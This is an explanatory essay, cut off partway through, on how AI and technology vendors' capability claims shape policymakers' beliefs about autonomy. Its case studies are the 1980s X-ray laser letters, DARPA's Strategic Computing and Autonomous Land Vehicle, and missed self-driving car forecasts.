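# How AI Companies' Capability Claims Shape What Policymakers Believe About AI Autonomy

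## What a capability claim is and how promises about technology work

A capability claim is a statement about what a technical system can do now, or will be able to do by some date. Governments rely on such claims when they buy weapons, write safety rules and set research budgets. In artificial intelligence (AI), many of these claims come from vendors, meaning organisations that gain if others buy, fund or believe in the system, including AI laboratories, arms makers and software firms. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in a spying campaign. Members of Congress were soon citing the figure.

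That figure is a claim about autonomy, meaning how much of a task a system completes without human decisions under stated conditions. Policymakers (here legislators, officials, regulators and military buyers) need to know how far such claims hold but can seldom check them. Believing too much can lead them to buy a system that cannot do the job or license one that is unsafe, while believing too little can mean a system is in use before they have written any rules for it. Sociologists were studying how people come to believe promises about technology long before current AI models existed, and most of what they know comes from studying other technologies, including missiles, microchips and organ transplants.

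### The five parts of an autonomy claim

A complete claim about autonomy covers the task, the share of the steps that the system performs without people, the conditions, the human supervision and the reliability. A headline has room for one or two of these. Readers fill in the rest, so two people can read the same sentence and imagine quite different machines.

In an invented example, a company tells a government that its agent (an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools) handles 90 percent of the work on tourist visas. The full claim might be that the agent does eighteen of the twenty steps needed to take an application from receipt to decision, for applicants who write in English and attach every document. An officer reads each proposed decision before the letter goes out, and in a trial, officers agreed with 97 of every 100 proposals.

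If only the supervision changes, so that the officer checks one decision in a hundred after the letters have gone, the company could keep its headline. But the system would now be turning people away itself instead of assisting officers. On the trial's figures, about 3 applicants in every 100 would receive a decision that an officer would have disputed, and the ministry would never hear of most of them.

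The share of steps can also mislead, because it gives every step the same weight, and the two that the agent leaves to a person might be the only two that call for judgment. Suppose, too, that the company had reported accuracy per step instead of per decision. If the agent gets each of its eighteen steps right 99 percent of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches them, it completes about 83 percent of files without a mistake (0.99^18). A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise "99 percent accuracy" for a system that makes a mistake in about one file in six. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, about 98 percent of files would have no mistakes.

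Statements about the future often specify even less. A promissory claim is a capability claim about the future made to win money, permission or attention. The Tech Policy Press podcast *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype* (Hendrix, 2026) played a recording of Elon Musk as an example of hype. Musk, whose companies sell AI, told the financier Laurence Fink that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and would be no later than the year after. The forecast includes a date but no task, conditions or measure of success, so when the date comes, Musk's admirers and critics can both point to evidence and neither has to concede.

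Formal methods for discounting a claim start from gaps like these. In politics, though, vagueness doesn't seem to hurt a claim, and there is some reason to think it helps.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about a technology's future shape what people do in the present. Its scholars set up the Expectations Network in 2002. The network's *About the network* gives stem cells and nanotechnology as typical of fields that rely on visionary claims and whose early hype often proves vastly out of proportion to the results. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) presented the approach in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe it as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it. They ask how people use expectations about the future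 now to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty.

The field's best-known mechanism predates the network. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that people convert promises into requirements, a process later scholars call the promise-requirement cycle. The visa agent can illustrate this cycle.

The cycle begins with a loose promise, such as that software will soon decide routine cases. The promise attracts interest, and people with money or authority make it more definite. The ministry sets a target (half of all tourist visas within three years, say), pays for a pilot and shelters the project from some of the usual competition and criticism. Sociologists call that shelter a protected space. The engineers now have to meet the target, although nobody has established that they can. At each milestone everyone compares the results with what the company promised, and the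 company strengthens, qualifies or withdraws the promise. Success wins more support. A shortfall may raise doubts, but those involved often tolerate it, and the cycle starts again with a revised promise. Over several rounds the gap between the promise and the results may shrink.

A ministry that enters this cycle starts by judging somebody else's claim. A year later it has a target, a budget line and perhaps a minister's speech to defend, and the claim has become partly its own. Van Lente's thesis describes the same change at several connected levels, up to a whole culture's faith in technology, which it illustrates with the worldwide race for high-definition television.

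*Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games*, by Parandian, Rip and te Kulve, examines drug delivery and large-area electronics, two fields where nanotechnology's early promise was broad and open-ended. The paper found that such promises were forceful in policy debate, presumably because each listener could read a favourite purpose into them. But their openness also kept companies from investing in particular products, since nobody had spelled out what customers would eventually want, and each party waited for another to move first. A government can therefore hear a great deal about a technology, and even build a strategy around it, while the firms that would have to deliver it hold back.

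Promises can also bring about what they describe. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) gives the example of Moore's Law, the expectation that the number of components on the best microchips will keep doubling at a regular pace. Chip makers believed it and planned their research and investment around it, which helped make it true. But belief was not enough by itself. MacKenzie adds that the physical and social world can be hard to change, and that many confident predictions about technology have failed as a result.

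### How people remember promises that failed

If people learned from broken promises, the cycle would presumably slow as one technology after another disappointed. Brown and Michael tested something close to this idea by asking people to look back on xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. They interviewed researchers, surgeons, officials and patients' representatives, ran focus groups with members of the public, and read two decades of earlier documents.

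In the early 1990s, new methods for altering animal genes made it seem that pig organs would soon be available for human patients. One leading British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. A government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed very close, with only one obstacle left, a violent immune reaction called hyperacute rejection. Researchers overcame it but then met other immune barriers. Nearly everyone interviewed later described early promise followed by disappointment, and several blamed commercial money or one prominent enthusiast.

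The regulator also said that the official committee on xenotransplantation had a transplant surgeon but no neurologist or neurosurgeon, because when it was founded everyone was thinking of whole organs, not of cells for treating the brain. The promise of whole-organ transplants thus determined which experts the state had at hand, and it continued to do so after the optimism behind it had faded. This is an example of Van Lente's conversion inside a regulatory body.

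Brown and Michael then asked whether stem cells, the new hope at the time, would run into the same problems. Their witnesses disagreed. A kidney surgeon who had been frank about the mistakes over pig organs expected no comparable trouble, because putting a pig's kidney into a person went against basic biology and using stem cells did not. A biotechnology researcher with a leading role at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh drew a broader lesson about promises, expecting stem cells to meet the same obstacles and attributing the optimism to people looking for funds.

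This is a small set of interviews, which Brown and Michael call a snapshot, and people who describe their past hopes make them neater than they were. The interviews still give a plausible reason why an official who has watched one technology fail may welcome the next. The official can always point to some technical difference between the two, and that difference is often real.

People who were disappointed did not forecast reliably either. The Roslin researcher thought the first phase of xenotransplantation was ending and wondered whether there would ever be a second. In January 2022, surgeons at the University of Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig's heart into a living patient, who survived for two months. In 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a pig kidney into a living patient. The promise of the early 1990s was wrong about the date by decades, but someone who concluded from the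 missed trials of 1996 that xenotransplantation had no future would also have been wrong.

### Why officials may be surer than engineers

Brown and Michael thought the surgeon and the researcher disagreed partly because they stood at different distances from the laboratory. They took the idea from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied how the American military and its contractors came to agree on the accuracy of nuclear missiles. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) calls it an oversimplification to expect people closer to a technology to be more confident in it, with engineers trusting the machine and strangers fearing it.

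MacKenzie's alternative is a curve that plots uncertainty against distance from the place where people produce the knowledge. Uncertainty is high among those who build and test the system and know how many judgments went into each figure. It is lowest among people who depend on the figure without having produced it. It rises again among outsiders who distrust the whole enterprise or have committed themselves to a rival. The dip in the middle is called the certainty trough.

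Barry Goldwater, who ran for president in 1964, was a skeptic from outside the missile programs. He wanted bombers to remain the main American deterrent and made the doubtful accuracy of missiles a campaign issue, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a reading group's blog post on MacKenzie's missile study. The missile makers also had doubts, but theirs came from knowing the tests.

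MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes a civilian case that fits the pattern fairly well. In the 1980s, researchers at the British Ministry of Defence designed a microchip called VIPER and set out to prove mathematically that the design met its specification. Newspapers and technical magazines reported that the chip was mathematically perfect, or free of design faults. A businessman invested much of a small firm's capital in a licence. Sales then disappointed, and computer scientists from Cambridge and from Austin, Texas, sharply criticised the claim of proof. The businessman sued for damages, but the firm failed before the case could be heard. The journalists and the customer could not judge a mathematical proof themselves, and they treated as settled one that experts doubted.

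Most policymakers who deal with AI are users of other people's knowledge in this sense. They read test results they did not produce and could not easily reproduce. If MacKenzie's pattern holds for them, an official who has adopted a system will tend to be surer of it than the engineers who built it, and the loudest doubts will come from people with a rival programme or a moral objection, whom the official has grounds to discount. This is an inference from the cases of missiles and transplants, and it needs its own evidence before anyone relies on it heavily.

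One objection is that the people who build AI systems do not always sound uncertain, and that some of the most confident statements come from the heads of the companies. Brown and Michael found the same thing among biotechnologists and proposed an explanation. A scientist who is also an entrepreneur produces knowledge in the laboratory, and feels the doubts that go with that, but speaks to investors as a user of the laboratory's results. On this account, an official who hears from a company's chief executive is hearing from someone at the bottom of the trough, where uncertainty is lowest, however much the chief executive knows about the engineering.

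Brown and Michael add that entrepreneurs gain as soon as expectations raise the share price, and have usually moved on to something newer by the time those expectations collapse. Investors, patients and public policymakers bear the later losses. Entrepreneurs therefore have little reason to restrain their promises when those promises most influence decisions.

The curve has weaknesses. The reading group's blogger objected that its horizontal axis mixes closeness to the work with political position, since Goldwater's doubts had more to do with bombers and an election than with distance from a test range. Climate modelling raises another problem, because the researchers who build the models also use them, and it is not obvious that builders are the best judges of a model they have worked on for years. Most importantly, a person's place on the curve does not show whether that person is right.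 The same blogger thought that the critics had a point about overstated accuracy, but that confidence in the missiles' ability to destroy enemy silos was reasonable after about 1960, and that the politicians who attacked the missiles were abusing the science.

### The hype cycle and the trade in expectations

Some organisations earn money by telling buyers which promises about technology to believe. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams, who have studied them for many years, call them promissory organisations. The best known is Gartner, a research firm that sells advice on information technology. Its most famous product is a curve called the hype cycle.

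Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, drew the hype cycle in 1995 for a single report, which proved so popular that the firm made it an annual publication. The curve plots expectations against time in five phases. A trigger, such as a laboratory result or an early demonstration, brings publicity. Expectations rise to an inflated peak, then drop into a "trough of disillusionment" (unrelated to MacKenzie's trough) as projects fail to deliver. They recover gradually as users learn what the technology is good for, and level off on a plateau when it enters ordinary use. Fenn has said that the chart was first meant to warn adopters. But she also thought that moving too late seriously harmed firms more often than moving too soon, and over time Gartner's clients came to use the chart to time their investments, treating the slump as a good moment to buy.

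Few technologies seem to follow the curve. In 2016, Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 onwards and found that only a handful of technologies had passed through a recognisable cycle, and that the charts had missed most of the important technologies in their early years. *The Economist* did its own count in 2024 and found that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through despondency to wide use. Many others spread without these swings, and it estimated that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never came out.

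By *The Economist*'s figures, technologies that fall into the trough of the curve fail more often than they recover. People who defend a disappointing technology by saying it is merely in the trough therefore haven't shown that it will recover. It is also unsafe to infer from heavy hype that a technology is about to crash, since many successful technologies never did.

Brown and Michael had already noticed that stories of this kind can be circular. People judge how young a technology is by how high the hopes for it are, then explain the high hopes by its youth. Avoiding this requires a measure of progress that does not depend on expectations. In 2026, Tomoya Akiyama, Yin Long and Yoshikuni Yoshida made a similar point, arguing that social dynamics alone can produce the whole curve, including the recovery, whatever the state of the technology.

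Gartner also ranks suppliers in its "Magic Quadrant" and names promising newcomers "Cool Vendors". Recent scholarship on the digital economy describes this as the taming of hype. Analysts cannot verify a promise about the future, but they can question the company in a briefing, ask it to justify its projections and compare it with its rivals. That is more scrutiny than a keynote speech receives. Companies have adapted by employing analyst-relations specialists, who coach them on how to present their promises within the analysts' categories and sometimes influence the categories themselves. When a vendor shows a ministry a good ranking, the official is therefore seeing a claim that analysts have questioned and the vendor has rehearsed, not the result of a test of the system. There is little evidence so far that the analysts' work restrains what chief executives say in public.

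### Belief and truth

All of this work explains why people believe promises, but none of it shows whether the promises are true. Many of the scholars leave that question out deliberately, following the sociologist David Bloor's 1976 principle of symmetry, which holds that true and false beliefs should be explained by the same kinds of cause. Chip makers rallied around Moore's Law and transplant surgeons around the pig organs of the 1990s for similar reasons: a respected source, a clear target, money, and fear of missing out. Studying that support alone could not have shown that Moore's Law would hold for decades while pig organs would miss their target date by a generation.

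Who profits from a claim about AI does not settle whether it is true, though this is easy to forget when the claimant is rich and the claim is grand. The guests on Hendrix's podcast belong to Hype Studies, a group that scholars founded in 2024 to treat hype as a form of power. One of its founders, the sociologist Andreu Belsunces, points out that some people have more capacity than others to influence what regulators and public funders think about a technology. The large AI companies do have more of this influence than most. But Belsunces also says that AI cannot deliver the profits it promises, and the journalist Marché Arends, another guest, lists the idea that artificial general intelligence "is a real thing" among harmful narratives. An analysis of who gains from the opposite view cannot establish these claims about markets and machines. Officials who reject a company's warning because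 the company profits from it, or accept it because the company is famous, are both judging the warning without checking whether it is true.

The study of expectations can explain why the ministry signed the contract for the visa agent, and why its officials may now be more confident in the agent than the company's own engineers are. But to check whether the agent agrees with experienced officers 97% of the time, someone other than the seller has to test it on a set of applications and count how often the decisions match.

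## The X-ray laser and Strategic Computing: Pentagon promises of the 1980s

Two American defence programmes of the 1980s left an unusually full record of what their promoters told officials and what their own scientists thought. One aimed to build a nuclear-powered laser for shooting down missiles. The other, Strategic Computing, aimed to build machines that could see, plan and drive. The laser was not an AI project, but it is included here because auditors later compared the letters praising it with letters its critic wrote but never sent, and such a comparison is rarely made for a capability claim. A national laboratory promoted the laser, and a government research agency promoted Strategic Computing. Neither was a company, but both stood to gain money if people believed their claims.

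### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence against nuclear missiles, and his speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which the University of California ran for the Department of Energy, were already working on a possible weapon called Excalibur. A nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods would explode in space. In the instant before the blast destroyed them, the rods would turn part of the bomb's energy into narrow beams of X-rays, each able to hit a distant missile.

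Edward Teller, a founder of the laboratory and a designer of the hydrogen bomb, and his protégé Lowell Wood were the laser's best-known advocates. Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, objected to three sets of statements that the two men made to senior officials. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined those statements in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an unclassified report with many of the numbers removed.

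In a letter of 22 December 1983, Teller told George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that Livermore had made an X-ray laser work in a nuclear test, that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the programme was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction six days later. His draft changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement" and added that many physics questions remained open and that nobody had established a military use for the device.

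The two phrases sound alike to a layman. At Livermore, "quantitative" meant that the computer models had come close to predicting the test, so the scientists broadly understood the laser. "Qualitative" meant a looser match and a looser understanding. But GAO found no agreement on how close a result had to be to count as quantitative. Teller, a theoretical physicist, thought the test had answered the basic scientific question and that only engineering remained.

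A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a far brighter design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles flew into its field of view. He told McFarlane that the design might be achieved "in principle" within a few years, given moderate support and "considerable luck". Super-Excalibur was then mostly calculations. Livermore had begun experiments on components but had not tried the concept in a nuclear test.

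Woodruff's draft reply to Nitze was much gloomier. He wrote that at current funding, even the original Excalibur would not reach its intended brightness before the end of the century. About $150 million a year for several years might achieve that, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. He described the desk-sized device as "not impossible, but very unlikely."

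The third set came in April 1985, when Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA. Wood said nuclear tests had met five conditions, and Woodruff disputed two of them. Woodruff also disliked the artist's drawings of the laser in use, which he thought made a theoretical calculation look like a reliable machine.

### How the objections stayed inside the laboratory

Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff send neither letter, and Woodruff complied. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist who had been briefed on the laser and knew Teller as a "technical optimist". He also said that nothing in the later letters violated the laws of physics and that they contained many qualifiers. His last reason was that Woodruff's reply asked an arms negotiator for funding, when such requests belonged in the Energy Department's budget process. These are reasonable points, but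 Teller's reputation for optimism could only protect readers who knew about it and could judge how much to discount his claims.

Woodruff did make his case in person. He saw Keyworth briefly in February 1984 and spent about two hours with Nitze a year later, though he left Nitze nothing in writing. He never raised his objections with McFarlane or Casey.

Classification made the problem worse because outside physicists could not see the data, so anyone qualified to dispute the letters probably worked for a laboratory that depended on the money. The secrecy rules also seem to have constrained Teller less than others. The Los Angeles Times' *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?* describes a reporter meeting him at San Jose airport in April 1985, where Teller talked into a tape recorder about a secret test held two weeks earlier and implied that it had succeeded.

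Woodruff resigned his post that October. Two years later, a scientists' group whose members largely opposed SDI gave one of his letters to the press. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that promising accounts of the laser's progress had helped Livermore win more federal money. Even after that, the Energy Secretary warned weapons scientists not to disagree publicly (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, 1988).

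At least one recipient had discounted the claims. On 11 June 1985, the day Teller was to see Reagan, Keyworth warned the White House chief of staff about Wood's "rather startling claims" and called the laser's feasibility uncertain (Keyworth, 1985, *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President*). He added that a working version would be a destabilising weapon of attack. Yet he thought the Energy Department could and should find the $50–80 million that Teller would probably request for tests, as a "hedge" against Soviet breakthroughs. Reagan's diary entry on the meeting records the bad news that Congress was cutting research funds at a critical moment, but does not mention feasibility.

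Keyworth's scepticism did not extend to the rest of Livermore's work. The same memo describes two other lasers there as breakthroughs that could allow a demonstration of SDI's feasibility by 1988–89, but SDI never fielded any laser.

### What the 1988 review concluded

Much of what GAO found favoured Teller and Wood. Through its official channel, which included Woodruff, the laboratory had made statements similar to most of those he called overly optimistic. Sixteen days after drafting his first correction, Woodruff told Keyworth in a memorandum that two of the three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. He used the weaker phrase for the third and said that nobody could yet judge the weapon's feasibility. Programme leaders had given White House advisers dates for Excalibur that fell within Teller's time frame, although those dates assumed funding that never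 came. Woodruff's deputy had described how many beams the device could aim in words much like Wood's.

The scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about whether the statements were accurate, and most of those who offered an opinion thought Super-Excalibur was conceivable or not impossible within a few years. Woodruff disputed two test results in Wood's briefing, but the laboratory believed those results at the time and corrected them only that summer. Two earlier inquiries for the Energy Department had found Teller and Wood optimistic but said they spoke as individuals. The officials who heard the two men told one of the investigators that they did not feel misled and that other advocates of "visionary" technology talked the same way.

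These findings are narrower than they look because GAO used the official channel's information as its standard without checking it, and did not decide whether either side was right. If the official channel was also too optimistic, agreement with it shows only that others shared Teller's optimism. "Not impossible" is a weak claim, and Woodruff had already made it in his own draft. Officials who relied on a claim also have little reason to admit that it misled them.

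GAO did not search the official records for claims like the one about the desk-sized module. Batzel told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported the desk-sized module claim, and later told GAO that no data refuted it. In an earlier review, GAO (1986) had called the laser a research programme with "many unresolved issues" and reported that Livermore scientists had questioned the accuracy of some test data. Representative Pete Stark thought the 1988 report was inaccurate and biased and asked for a retraction, but GAO stood by it, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

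Livermore never produced the weapon. Keyworth gave the best defence of the research. He argued that if the Soviet Union could build such a laser, American satellites would be in danger, so it was worth finding out whether the physics worked, even if it turned out not to. That is a good argument for funding experiments, and Teller could have made it without his claim about a laser the size of an executive desk.

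### How DARPA sold Strategic Computing

Robert Cooper, the director of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), did not believe SDI would work and was glad to hand its technologies to a separate office. Meanwhile, he was selling Congress his own programme, Strategic Computing. The fullest account of it is Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the history and then withdrew its support. The two historians never got complete access to the agency's files, but they interviewed most of the main figures.

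Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, conceived the programme. He wanted to fund better chips, new computer designs and AI software, and expected useful machines to follow in ways nobody could specify in advance. Cooper thought Congress would never pay for that, and wanted military products with dates attached. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to the agency, rewrite the plan around such products. Kahn found the result "inflammatory", but agreed to supply the timelines Cooper wanted, using forecasts from experts around the country, on condition that the document carry no author's name.

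DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) appeared that October. It put the cost at about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in fiscal year 1984 and reaching $150 million in 1986. By 1993 the agency had spent an extra $1 billion on computer research, by Roland and Shiman's count. The plan offered each military service a demonstration project:

- For the Army, an autonomous land vehicle that could cross up to 50 km of country, scout a target and report back.
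- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" that would monitor the aircraft, understand speech in a noisy cockpit and advise on tactics.
- For the Navy, a battle management system that would help commanders weigh their options under uncertainty.

The plan openly stated how far existing machines fell short. To drive at up to 60 km/h, the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when the most powerful conventional computers managed 30 to 40 million. The new machine had to be about 250 to 3,300 times as fast, fit in 15 cubic feet at most, and draw less than a kilowatt. An earlier draft had admitted that success depended on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody can schedule, yet the final version included timelines running to 1993.

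DARPA wrote down the promise-requirement cycle as a method, whereas historians usually reconstruct it afterwards. "Applications drive requirements of intelligent functions," the agency wrote in its plan, and those functions in turn set requirements for computers and chips. DARPA called this "pull". Machine vision researchers thus had to meet requirements and deadlines based on a vehicle that did not exist, and that Cooper wanted largely because Congress could picture it.

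Roland and Shiman describe two diagrams that let different readers see different programmes. Computer scientists liked a pyramid with basic technology at the bottom, while Congress liked a timeline of milestones, though the accompanying text warned that the timelines could change. Many computer scientists doubted the claims but welcomed the money, and treated any exaggeration as DARPA's problem. Cooper and his superior at the Pentagon also paid for a study of military uses by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel. The board endorsed the three projects more than a year after the plan came out, with two members dissenting.

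### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager in charge of the vehicle, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule was realistic. He thought their answers too cautious and, as he later recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". The researchers objected, and the two sides settled on a compromise that Kelly considered too easy and the researchers considered too hard.

*Developing Technologies for Army Autonomous Land Vehicles* (Leighty and Lane, 1985) listed the resulting yearly targets, which the table below compares with what happened. The final target speed is uncertain because the Army paper gives 50 km/h, while the National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) says the 1983 plan called for 80 km/h on roads by 1990.

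| Year | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2 km of paved road at up to 10 km/h | Met |
| 1986 | 5 km of road at up to 20 km/h, avoiding obstacles | Good road-following run in June; obstacle software not yet ready |
| 1987 | 5 km of open desert at up to 5 km/h, on a route the vehicle plans | Cross-country run on a self-planned route in summer; on the road in November, 20 km/h at best and up to 8 km/h around obstacles |
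| 1988 | 20 km through a road network at up to 20 km/h, using landmarks | DARPA cancelled the project in April |
| 1989 | 20 km of desert with obstacles at up to 10 km/h | Not attempted |
| 1990 | 20 km of woodland, and 50 km of roads at up to 50 km/h | Not attempted |

Martin Marietta, an aerospace company, won the main contract in August 1984, worth $10.6 million over 42 months. Technical detail may not have mattered much in the bidding for this work. In *Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project*, Shapiro remembers joining a team whose 300-page proposal covered the problem, the company's capabilities and the management plan but included no technical approach.

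DARPA soon added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first one planned. Roland and Shiman suggest that the agency may have wanted it to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. Martin had nine months and could not wait for new research, so it bought most of the parts off the shelf. The researchers who were supposed to supply better vision software for the vehicle began receiving their contracts only in January 1985, and some waited until 1986.

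The machine was a white fibreglass box on eight wheels, ten feet high. A video camera on the front sent pictures to a computer, which searched for the edges of the road and calculated points along the middle. A second program turned those points into a path, and a third steered the vehicle along it. Later that year the computer took 1.75 seconds to process each picture, so at 10 km/h the vehicle moved nearly five metres between pictures.

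The rules of the May test were forgiving. The road was paved and generally straight, and the vehicle could drive blind for up to a quarter of the distance. It covered 1,016 metres in 1,060 seconds, about 3.5 km/h, with 870 metres under visual control. (Leighty and Lane give 5 km/h for this run.) DARPA said this was 100 times faster than any autonomous vehicle had driven before. That may well have been true, but the vehicle had followed an easy road at less than walking pace.

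Little of this carried over to harder conditions. Shadows, asphalt patches, tracked-in dirt and low autumn sun on the pebbles in the tarmac all confused the vehicle. The first road-following method worked in the laboratory, but outdoors it sometimes calculated that the road had folded back under itself. Its replacement ran quickly because it assumed that the ground was perfectly flat. A third method handled hills but failed on curves, and a fourth handled curves but ran too slowly on the onboard computers.

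Martin responded by working towards the next test. It chose conservative technology, kept using the flat-ground method for a time despite its limits, and ran more than 400 trials in the two months before one demonstration. Kelly invited reporters to watch, and DARPA added a yearly preview on top of the yearly demonstration. Roland and Shiman call this the tyranny of the demonstration. The vehicle was also meant to be a test bed where university researchers could try risky ideas, but rehearsals left too little time for this. Chuck Thorpe of Carnegie Mellon University feared that the programme's scientific goals would be "subverted in favor of engineering and demos".

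The researchers wanted a slower schedule, and the contractor, Martin Marietta, wanted tests it could pass. DARPA, the customer, raised the targets because it had to sell the program to Congress every year to get money.

By 1987 the vehicle had improved a lot. That summer it became the first autonomous vehicle to drive off-road on a route it had chosen itself, using a digital map and its own sensors to steer around gullies, bushes and rock outcrops. In November it averaged 14 km/h on the road, 4 km/h faster than the test required, and avoided plastic trash cans.

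The day after that success, a panel of DARPA officials and researchers met at the test site to review the programme. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon praised Martin's work but called the programme "too much demo-driven", with much of the effort going into finding existing techniques that would get the vehicle through a demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept the vehicle as a test bed, at $3–4 million a year, but few researchers used it. The Army was the intended user but had no requirement for such a vehicle. One officer complained that it would be an easy target because it was huge, slow and painted white. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, days after Kelly left the agency.

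An official who followed only the demonstrations would have seen an almost unbroken run of successes and then a cancellation. The results were real, but Martin had concentrated on the abilities each test required, so passing the tests was little indication of whether the vehicle would be driving through woods in 1990.

### The case for ambitious targets

Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, though it had some remarkable technical successes. Its defenders say that a research programme should work this way, because targets are meant to guide research and a target that everybody expects to hit does not do that. The plan asked for goals that were "aggressive but feasible". Cooper also had a democratic argument of sorts, which was that Congress has nothing to check when it funds a "technology base" but can see when a vehicle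 fails to reach a set speed by a set date.

The other two projects give this argument some support. Naval officers at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii set the requirements for the battle management software themselves and tried each version on live data in a room next to the operations centre. The software became the most successful of the three applications. The pilot's associate did less well. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, a sympathetic account, describes a 1988 simulation in which Lockheed's version found a stuck fuel valve and replanned a mission, but took 180 minutes to process 30 minutes of flying. The Air Force hoped to have it in aircraft within about three years, but it never reached them. According to the same account, the planners forecast well how fast computers would improve. Speech recognition, which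 benefited from the better hardware, met its numerical goals.

The planners' forecasts were therefore fairly reliable for components and much less so for whole machines working outdoors. Pull seems to have worked best where a user wanted the product and the developers had time to adopt new research. The land vehicle had neither advantage, and Roland and Shiman judge that it stifled new technology instead of pulling it along.

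The vehicle's longer-term legacy is better. The National Academies called it the next major advance in outdoor autonomous mobility. Carnegie Mellon used money from the programme's vision research to build a cheaper van called Navlab, which ran slowly with graduate students on board, and the team had no yearly demonstration to prepare for. Navlab's successor, built on an army truck in the 1990s, used neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had discounted, to drive on the highway at up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h). That beat even the higher version of the 1990 road target, though a few years late.

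## Driverless cars: forecasts, product names and the laws written around them

In the mid-2010s, car makers and technology companies began promising the public self-driving vehicles, roughly what DARPA had promised the Army thirty years earlier. Their deadlines were shorter than DARPA's, and they attached them to products that anyone could ride in or buy. Members of Congress heard the promises at hearings and tried the cars in demonstrations, and in 2017 the House passed a bill to get them onto the road faster. The companies missed most of their deadlines, but by September 2026 one of them was giving about 357,000 driverless rides a week in California alone.

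### Forecasts and what became of them

The Volvo and Lyft forecasts in the table come from testimony to a House subcommittee in February 2017, printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Self-Driving Cars* (2018). The companies or their executives announced the others publicly. All the forecasts are well known, so they cannot be used to estimate the industry's average error.

| Company | Forecast | What happened |
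|---|---|---|
| Google (its project became Waymo) | March 2015: the project's leader wanted driverless cars ready before an 11-year-old son reached driving age, in about four and a half years | Public driverless rides began in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| Ford | August 2016: a car without steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021 | Argo AI, the self-driving firm that Ford backed, closed in October 2022 with no such car in service |
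| Tesla | October 2016: a car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| Lyft | February 2017: a pilot in a major city that year, with customers riding in an autonomous vehicle | Began in Boston in December 2017, with a safety driver |
| Volvo | February 2017: cars that drive unsupervised on selected commuter roads, offered to customers in 2021 | Volvo sold no such car in 2021 |
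| General Motors (Cruise) | November 2017: a large robotaxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides began in San Francisco in June 2022; California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian; GM stopped funding the service in December 2024 |
| Waymo | Early 2018: a driverless taxi service open to the public in Phoenix that year | Opened in December 2018 with safety drivers; driverless from October 2020 |
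| Tesla | April 2019: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | A small service opened in Austin in June 2025, with a Tesla employee in each car |

Lyft and Waymo both launched on time by keeping a person at the wheel. Lyft had not said in its testimony whether there would be one.

GM gave investors a more specific timeline than it gave Congress. In February 2017, the subcommittee's chairman, Robert Latta, asked for a timeline, and GM's Michael Ableson described a series of steps but gave no date. He said GM would remove the drivers only when it had enough data to convince itself that the cars were ready. Nine months later, the company gave its investors a date, which it missed. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, also refused to give Congress a date.

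### "Full Self-Driving" and the levels of automation

SAE International, an engineers' standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can handle several parts of driving at once, such as steering and speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. At Level 3, a person stays on standby to take over. Volvo told Congress that it would skip this level because that person might have only seconds to react. At Level 4, the car drives itself without a driver, but only in certain places or conditions.

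A passenger can't tell a car's automation level by watching it drive. A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car may handle the same ten miles equally well, but the Level 2 car still needs a human driver to watch for hazards such as a stopped truck.

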